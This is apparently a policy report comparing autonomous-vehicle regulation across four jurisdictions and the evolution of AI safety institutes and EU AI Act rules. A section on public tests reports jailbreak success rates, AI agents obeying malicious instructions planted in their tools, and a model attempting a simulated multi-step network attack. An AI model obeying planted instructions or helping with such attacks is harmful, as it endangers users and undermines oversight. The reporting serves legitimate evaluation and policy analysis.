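| **Proof before driverless service** | Vehicle approval and evidence of safe, legal driving; a permit for pilots | Safety plans, test scenarios, an approved operating area | Test distances set by each city; national tests from July 2027 | California: evidence at each permit stage. Texas: the company's declaration |
| **Who decides** | Transport secretary, with local consent for taxi-like pilots | KBA, then the state authority | Cities for services, MIIT for vehicle models | State agencies |
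| **Who is liable** | Insurer pays, then can claim from the company at fault | Owner, through the insurer | Varies by city; a draft law makes manufacturers answer for traffic offences | Courts decide |
| **Checks and reporting in use** | Fleet monitoring, annual public report | Owner's inspections; KBA can demand access to software | Oversight throughout the vehicle's use, under the 2027 standard | Crash reports to NHTSA; California also collects its own |
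| **Power to suspend** | Transport secretary | KBA for the vehicle, state for the area | Cities and ministries | California's agencies; Texas only since May 2026 |
| **Champion's position when the rule was made** | Wayve was testing | Strong carmakers, no driverless product | Baidu already had large fleets before the national standard | Google was testing in California in 2012; Tesla was launching in Texas in 2025 |
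| **Stated industrial aim** | Jobs, growth, early pilots | Leading supplier and leading market | Large-scale use by 2030 | Arizona: attract companies. Federal government: beat China |

### How well the four mechanisms fit

The desire to help a company explains well why Arizona loosened its rules. It also explains the timing of Britain's pilots, but not their content. Ministers brought the date forward without removing the checks, and a driverless passenger pilot still needs four approvals, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

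California fits the pattern worst, because it is home to Waymo and ought to be lenient but has been strict. On 11 November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Three cars had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California's order therefore led Waymo to take its cars off freeways in Phoenix and Austin, where the state has no authority.

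China's new standard is the best example of tightening rules to win trust, because Chinese companies need foreign regulators to trust their cars. Britain fits this pattern least, because its government kept the proposed benchmark at the legal minimum, although a higher one might have won more trust.

There is little evidence that governments write rules around a national champion's technology. China fits this idea least, since its standard favours no company's sensors even though the ministry that promotes the industry led the work. In Britain, officials may be learning from one company what good evidence looks like. That would be a subtler form of the same influence, and it would take years to show in a rule.

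Governments have raised rivals' costs mainly by restricting market access, through the American ban on Chinese software and the Chinese mapping licences, and much less through safety standards. Germany is the weakest example of a government raising rivals' costs, because the daily duties it imposes on operators burden Volkswagen's ride service as well as its competitors.

### Other explanations

Legal tradition explains the liability row better than industrial strategy does. CMS, another law firm, says countries differ most on liability, and that Germany adapted its traffic law while Britain passed a dedicated statute tied to compulsory insurance, each building on existing arrangements. But tradition changes slowly, so it cannot explain why Texas required no permit in 2017 but required authorisation in 2026.

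*Regulatory Divergence in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* contrasts a decentralised United States with a harmonised EU and a centralised China that also runs local pilots. These differences determine whether local governments can compete for companies, but not how they use that freedom. California and Arizona took opposite approaches under the same federal standards. Shenzhen behaves much like an American state, although China is not a federation.

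Crashes explain sudden enforcement. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and China reportedly stopped issuing permits after the Wuhan breakdown. But crashes explain the laws themselves poorly, since Germany and Britain legislated before they had any driverless service that could crash, and Arizona kept its approach after a death.

Unions and city politicians have had the most influence where the law gave them the power to refuse. London can withhold consent, a power that San Francisco and Austin lacked when they objected. Many of the objections from unions and politicians had little to do with driving safety, so their influence explains delays better than it explains safety standards.

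Technological maturity is the strongest rival explanation for where services run. IMO (2026), a Swiss mobility institute, observes that people in Europe can still hardly use a self-driving car on public roads, years after a German law opened that country's roads to them. Maturity may also explain some of the rules. A government with an advanced company at home usually also has better evidence about the technology, and that evidence could justify the same rule that favouritism would produce.

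Four countries are too few to separate these influences. If the industrial aim and its five rivals were yes-or-no conditions, they could combine in 64 ways, and four countries could show at most four of them. All four countries also had the industrial aim in some form, so none shows what a government without it would have done. The closest case is California, where permit agencies without that aim wrote the strictest American rules, but evidence from one state is only suggestive. The cases are also not independent, because governments copy one another and negotiated a common UN text. Zenzic's *International CAM Landscape 2026 Report* (2026), from a British body that promotes automated transport, compares 11 markets. A sample of that size would help if researchers dated each rule and recorded what the local champion could do at the time.

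### Were the stricter regimes safer?

The best safety evidence comes from a single company, Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. The human figures cover everyone driving a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human injury figure upwards because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

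These figures update a study by Waymo's researchers that used the same methods and covered 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Over almost five times the distance, the reductions are 93% and 86%, so the advantage has lasted as the service has grown. But Waymo chose the benchmarks, which exclude freeways, where the failures behind California's order happened.

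Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide a more independent check. They work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. That rate was 68% lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

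Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although their underlying rates of 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers are quite different from Waymo's. They excluded many minor complaints of pain and did not adjust for crashes that humans never reported, whereas Waymo included such complaints and made that adjustment. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

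IIHS and Waymo agree less about individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crash. The comparison groups also differ, because IIHS includes drivers in Oakland and other surrounding areas, and Waymo gives more weight to dense streets where people crash more often. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. Almost half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people could be hurt.

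The insurance evidence is older. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's newer cars could explain some of the difference, but Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% and 90% even against human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 with modern safety features. Claims are a useful second measure, though they depend on who is blamed as well as on how often cars crash.

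None of these studies compares Waymo with the careful drivers used as the legal benchmark. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can directly calculate the crash rate for that kind of driving.

A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behavior, and a regulator that waited for injury statistics to worsen would act too late. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November NHTSA was investigating whether Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall.

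Waymo's crash figures do not show that states with strict rules are safer. Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.52 in Austin, where rules are lenient, and 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, where they are strict. Different streets could easily produce these gaps, and Waymo may use the practices it developed under California's rules in every state. The main benefit of a strict regime would come from stopping bad companies or keeping them out.

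Mileage is missing for those companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, which would be 10 crashes per million miles if they had driven 5 million miles, far worse than human drivers, but 2 per million if they had driven 25 million, far better. California collects test mileage, which exceeded 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), but a safety driver can prevent crashes during a test. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show what kind of crash a fleet is prone to, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash ten times as often as another.

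The same gap makes it impossible to rank countries. Germany and Britain have no record of regular driverless service, and having no crashes over almost no miles is not evidence of safety. China has driverless fleets, but a fair comparison would need mileage, crash reports and human crash rates recorded on similar terms. A country that recorded only serious crashes would look safer than one that also recorded minor ones. Teoh and colleagues want the United States to require monthly mileage reports by location. They also think the damage threshold NHTSA introduced in 2025 makes comparison with human drivers easier, so that year's cuts to crash reporting had some benefit for researchers.

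### What changes with frontier models

When a robotaxi injures people, they are close to the authority that approved it, but much of the harm from an AI model may fall abroad, where the government that wrote the rules has little reason to count it. Strict rules for AI models also protect a country's own citizens less than strict rules for robotaxis do, because foreign models can still reach them. Both differences strengthen the influence of industrial strategy on AI safety standards, unless the danger is so large that the harm at home alone outweighs the industry's value.

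The lack of a human benchmark also strengthens it, mainly through the design of rules. A frontier model may write software, give medical advice and explain chemistry in the same hour, often faster than any person could, and no licensed human's conduct could serve as the standard for all of it. Lawmakers are therefore likely to require procedures, and the easiest to require are those that leading developers already follow. The difference from vehicles is smaller than it looks, however, because the "careful and competent" standard has also left officials a great deal of discretion.

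Nobody counts harm from AI models in the way that American authorities count robotaxi crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) could estimate 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving vehicles because California publishes mileage, though the estimate divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Chatbot use has no comparable unit, since a request for a poem and a request for help with a virus are each one query. Ministers can therefore point to jobs and investment while the harm goes unmeasured, which strengthens the influence of industrial goals on safety standards. The lack of data may also make policy more erratic, because one frightening incident could affect it more than years of unrecorded small ones.

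A company can serve an AI model from abroad, but a taxi company has to operate where its passengers are. If a law applies only to AI developers located in a country, they can move and keep their customers there, which makes their threat to leave more powerful. If it applies to anyone who offers a model to people in that country, moving doesn't exempt them. Such a law weakens the pull of industrial strategy on safety standards, provided the market is too valuable to abandon. A small country that tried it might lose access to the best models.

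Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Those two countries therefore have more reason to be lenient, and their officials can argue that any delay helps the other country. A government with no leading developer has less to protect, but it may still be lenient in the hope of growing one or attracting an office, as Arizona was with cars built elsewhere.

### Predictions for AI rules

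If the vehicle cases are a good guide, and these differences work as described, then:

1. Governments that host leading developers will ask them to publish, report and test, but will rarely make a release wait for approval. If legal tradition matters more, China will require approval anyway, as it does for cars.
2. State testing bodies will get access to models more easily than they get power over them, because a test that cannot delay a release costs a developer little.
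3. Industrial aims will affect start dates, thresholds and who bears the duties more than the stated level of safety. A threshold just above a domestic developer's largest model would be a telling sign.
4. The required procedures will resemble what leading developers already do. A law that made all of them change their practice substantially would count against this.
5. Large markets without a leading developer will write the strictest rules, then soften or postpone them when a domestic company has something to lose.
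6. A state whose developers are unlikely to leave, such as California, will be stricter than a national government that believes it is in a race, and the national government will try to override it.
7. Authorities will tighten enforcement after a visible incident, and will do little about harm that nobody has counted.

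## National AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. A developer can refuse to show either institute its new model and release it anyway, whereas a carmaker needs permission from the KBA, Germany's vehicle authority, before it can run driverless vans there. Developers have nevertheless voluntarily given the institutes early access to many of the most powerful models. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institute's name, and the American institute's mandate now openly favours American companies.

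### How an institute tests a model

In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the American developer Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institutes tested the model on tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. They shared early findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October, and published a report four weeks later. The safeguards had often failed, and Anthropic alone decided what to do about it.

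The developer controls much of what a safety institute's tests can find. It decides how many days the testers get and whether they can also test a version without safeguards, which would show what the model could do if someone later bypassed those safeguards. If a full set of tests takes three weeks and the developer allows one week, the testers have to skip most of them. Reporting flaws privately first is sensible, because a public report would help attackers before the developer had fixed them.

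Safety institutes can test a model after its release without an agreement with the developer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test that the British and American bodies carried out between those dates. The model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and completed it in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. The two bodies could use the result to warn network defenders but not to delay the release of the weights, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

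*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists powers that Britain lacks. Nobody in Britain can make a developer hand over a model, report an incident, prove its safety claims to an independent expert or stop a release. The report also finds too few controls on models that companies use internally before releasing them. The power to stop a release matters most when the institute and a developer disagree. If the institute's scientists think a model gives real help with making a nerve agent and the developer thinks it doesn't, the developer can still release it.

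### From safety to security in Britain

Rishi Sunak's government turned an existing AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government described the institute as working "for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK. It wanted the institute to study every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to eWeek.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), by two writers on technology policy, credits the British institute with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. It also reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The institute's annual budget is about eight times the American center's $10 million, or roughly $80 million, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026),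 an Associated Press story. The latest British Budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much of this will go to the institute.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a narrower job covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would raise public confidence in AI to "drive its uptake across the economy". Kyle insisted that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had always been on security. They were at least partly right, because the institute has kept working on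 loss of control. In November 2026 it briefed the prime minister on the danger of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction.

The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic, which the government's Sovereign AI unit had arranged. Anthropic would help ministers find uses for AI in public services, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that government agencies would use Claude. The government signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. These agreements made the government a potential customer of the companies whose models its institute tests. A department that plans to use Claude may not want to hear bad news about it, but it also has a practical reason to find out whether the model is safe.

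Industrial strategy partly explains the new name. Kyle opened his statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) with a plan to create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and argued that this was impossible without managing the risks. But foreign policy fits the timing at least as well. Kyle announced the change days after JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. Bias and free speech were the subjects most likely to irritate the new American administration, and the institute needed access to American models. No published document shows that Washington asked for the change.

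### The American institute becomes a center for standards

The Biden administration placed its AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety and write tests and guidelines. Officials argued that safety would help innovation. In late 2024, they set up a group to test models for national security risks.

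In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

| Mandate | Risks | Competitiveness | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, 2023** | Everything from bias to loss of control | Little emphasis | No special task |
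| **Britain, 2025** | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Public confidence, uptake, growth | No special task |
| **US, 2023–24** | Safety in general, with national security added | Safe innovation | No special task |
| **US, 2025** | Mainly national security | American leadership, resistance to foreign rules | Assess "adversary" models and their adoption |

Both governments moved towards security and growth, but only the US government instructed its testers to compare domestic companies with foreign ones and to defend the domestic companies abroad.

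The government intended the center mainly to serve the country's industry, but has run it badly. In April 2026 it removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has also run the center since then.

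In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that had agreed to let the center test their models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Within days the Commerce Department took down the web page describing these agreements, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. Deleting the page does not cancel the agreements, but it makes it harder for the public to know what the companies promised.

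In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more money and attention.

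Companies also help the center develop its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in October for judging the risks of models in chemistry. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. This is another case of the problem in Puller's model, since a company that helps write a test can propose one its owner's products will pass. The center may have had little choice, because it can't hire many chemists with $10 million.

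### Public tests of Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the center to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish the results. In September NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in which the center compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

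The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. One American model cost 35% less to run at a similar level of performance. The safety gap was much wider. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testers also had each model act as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out a user's task, and planted malicious instructions for it to find. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model followed these instructions 12 times as often as those based on the leading American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

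These safety differences are large, and a company choosing a model should know about them. But the 8% matters too, because if each request had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten would get at least one answer 57% of the time. Lutnick did not draw attention to this in his statement and declared that "American AI dominates". The test of political narratives also covered only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated American or Russian propaganda would not have scored badly.

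The center's published evaluations include American models mainly for comparison, whereas its predecessor published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. When the center's testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, they told the company privately. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day and then publicly disclosed the episode. In DeepSeek's case, a cabinet secretary publicized the flaws in a press release.

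Security concerns justify some of this difference. A developer that holds the only copy of a model can fix it after a private report, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so its users need a public warning. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The company also had no testing agreement with the American government, and NIST warned that its models' weaknesses and censorship could threaten national security.

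However, this reason applies to open weights, which American companies also publish. One of the OpenAI models in the comparison, gpt-oss, was open-weight. The center could publish the same tests for every widely used open-weight model from any country and still warn the public about DeepSeek. UK AISI comes closer to this. It explained that it chose two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for a public test because they were candidates to lead open-weight models in cyber capability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports UK AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed during the year.

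Britain's institute also publishes results for American models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 32-step network attack that it later gave Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today, and solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest cybersecurity tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. Kimi K3 succeeded once at the network attack, but the difference could easily be chance. In another part of the Kimi K3 assessment, the leading American models produced complete exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder. The American models were therefore better at hacking. Kimi K3 may still be more worrying because anybody can download it and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

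In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the American center to pause public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July, and Britain's involvement may explain the exception. Khanna also complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, so the restrictions did not protect only American companies. Republican senator Ted Budd also questioned the pause in a letter published by his office (2026).

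### Institutes elsewhere and their network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar bodies, many of which had British help. Their jobs vary considerably:

- **Mainly test.** Singapore put its institute in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and it has led joint tests of models in several languages. South Korea opened its institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. It also promotes industry, since its first director said it would help Korean companies compete abroad and would not regulate them.
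- **Mainly coordinate.** Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, brings ministries together and publishes guides to testing. France's links existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. Canada's started with C$50 million over five years and mostly supports research.
- **Mainly promote.** India's belongs to a national programme for building up domestic AI, and works through universities and other partners. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, connects existing research organisations and represents Chinese safety work abroad.

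These groups are approximate, because a small institute may run a few tests one year and mostly hold meetings the next. France wants its AI developer Mistral to succeed, but it gave its institute a modest coordinating role. Wanting a national champion therefore does not by itself lead a government to build a strong testing body.

Ten members, including the European Union and the United States but not China or India, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again dropping "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. Members run joint tests and have published a list of good practices and open questions about evaluation. This cooperation can keep a developer from facing ten incompatible tests. However, the network cannot compel a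 company to take a test, and each member sets its own policies.

### Few new powers in 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary, classified process, led by security agencies, for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers.

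The order gives the government a clearer route to early access but no power to demand it. Congress may write the center into law and authorise its funding. A House committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center. Developers can benefit from a respected government tester whose approval reassures customers, especially if the tester can't delay their products.

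British ministers have been similarly reluctant. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them and other countries the institute's help with testing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, but none of these statements lets the institute require a company to hand over a model.

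### Access for Britain, support for American companies

A country without a leading developer would have reason to use an institute to gain influence and access to models, while a country that hosts the developers would have reason to use one to support them. Britain fits the first description well, since Google owns DeepMind and most of the other leading developers are American or Chinese. Through the institute, British officials have seen some of these developers' models before their public release, helped other countries copy its methods and gained a leading place in the network of institutes.

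The institute depends on developers for access to their models. A developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model, so the institute has reason to be careful about what it publishes. Its figures on GPT-5.5's hacking skill are a poor test of its independence, because OpenAI might not mind customers hearing how capable the model is. Publishing a finding that a company had ignored a serious warning would be a better test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute's access has been under threat, and want it to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers.

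The MPs' committee thinks Britain could become a global leader in exporting "AI assurance", the business of testing AI systems and vouching for them. A reputation for tough testing would help sell that service, so in this case the industrial aim favours stricter standards. But the same aim could also make the government keener to sell tests to developers than to require them.

The American center supports the second half of the proposition less consistently. Its 2025 mandate and the DeepSeek report very openly support domestic companies. But the United States already hosted these companies in 2024, when the earlier institute published the failures of Claude's safeguards. The administration changed in between, so party politics explains the timing better than the country's position as host does. Industrial strategy also fails to explain the events of 2026. A government that wanted the center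 to advertise American AI would be unlikely to give it an eighth of the British institute's budget, tell it to stop publishing and go through two directors in four months.

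## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission has powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, fine it and, in extreme cases, take a model off the European market. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented this by pushing for codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the developers of powerful models, partly to protect two young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The strictest duties have so far fallen mainly on American developers, while those the EU has since postponed fall more on European industry.

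### The dispute of November 2023

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 dealt mostly with uses of AI. It banned a few and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring. A model like GPT-4 did not fit this approach because it can score loans, write poems and answer medical questions. Parliament therefore added duties for the developers of such models, then known as foundation models and now called general-purpose models in the law. By the autumn of 2023, Parliament and Spain, which was negotiating for the member governments, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, these included red-teaming before release, in which testers try to get round a model's safeguards, and outside audits afterwards.

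On 10 November several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the negotiators to drop this approach. Parliament's negotiators walked out because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

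About a week later the three governments agreed on a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that developers would publish data sheets on each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that a European body would write guidelines. The word "mandatory" was misleading, because the rules would bind only companies that signed up and there would be no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

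The three governments wanted one light code for all developers, with no special treatment for small European ones. Parliament had at first considered binding only the large, mostly American developers, but the governments objected that customers might then trust the smaller companies less.

### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral in Paris that spring. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding from investors including Bosch and SAP. Both trained their own models, so they would have had to pay for whatever tests and paperwork the law required, and they had far less revenue than Google.

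The evidence of an industrial motive is unusually direct. France and Germany argued in the negotiations that the proposed rules would hurt companies such as Mistral. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, wrote that the French, German and Italian governments had changed course under pressure from their domestic AI companies. The AI Now Institute cites reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied heavily. Cédric O, who advised Mistral and had invested in it, had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister.

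The lobbying may have strengthened a view the French government already held. Macron had announced €1.5 billion for AI in 2018 and another €1.5 billion in 2021, and had said he wanted AI "champions". As a minister, O had called it "nonsense" to put regulation before innovation. Companies that mostly buy AI were worried too. In June 2023, Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken were among those that signed a letter warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

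The governments also argued, in a passage that TechInformed quotes, that the danger came from the way people apply AI, not from the technology. That argument favors regulating the hospital that uses a model rather than the developer, but a hospital cannot retrain a model or examine its training data. If the law covers only applications, thousands of businesses have to work around a flaw that the developer could fix once. In Laufer and colleagues' model, such a law can also lead the developer to stop investing in safety.

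On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models from the AI Act would be "a historic failure". The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that a middle ground was possible. By 27 November, the Commission had proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

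| Version | All models | Most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce risks, check data, register the model | No separate tier |
| Parliament and Spain, autumn 2023 | Lighter duties | Red-teaming before release, outside audits after |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Data sheets under a code, no sanctions at first | Nothing extra |
| Final law | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

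The three governments failed to remove the binding duties, but the deal left out the compulsory outside audit. Macron was still unhappy and warned that the law would need to be reconsidered if Europe lost its AI pioneers. Less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake in the company. The announcement annoyed members of Parliament who had been told that light rules would keep Europe independent of American companies.

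### What the law requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it. The Commission's guidelines define such a model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

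The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the AI Office, test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of such risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

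None of this is pre-approval. A developer that has done its tests can release a model without waiting for the Commission's consent.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are excused from most of the documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. It suited Mistral, which had made its name with open models, and France, which was funding open-source AI, but it helps Meta, Chinese developers and universities just as much. There is also a reasonable argument for the exemption, because outsiders can examine a model they can download. The exemption's weakness is that the Commission cannot recall copies people already have.

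### Did the threshold spare European companies?

When the negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini Ultra were above it, so at first it covered no European developer. This gave Mistral a better position against OpenAI than the three governments' own proposal would have, since their code would have applied to both companies equally. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the law raised the costs of Mistral's rivals.

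The figure still seems to have been chosen more to cover GPT-4 than to favour Mistral. An American executive order had used 10²⁶ a few weeks earlier, which would have given Mistral much more room to grow but covered no existing model.

Since then developers have found ways to get more from each operation. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The usual estimate of training compute (six times parameters times tokens) counts only the parameters in use. Mistral did not publish token counts for its two models in the table, so the table gives the number of tokens at which each would cross the threshold.

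| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 123 billion | Unpublished | Over 10²⁵ above 13.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 41 billion of 675 billion | Unpublished | Over 10²⁵ above 41 trillion tokens |

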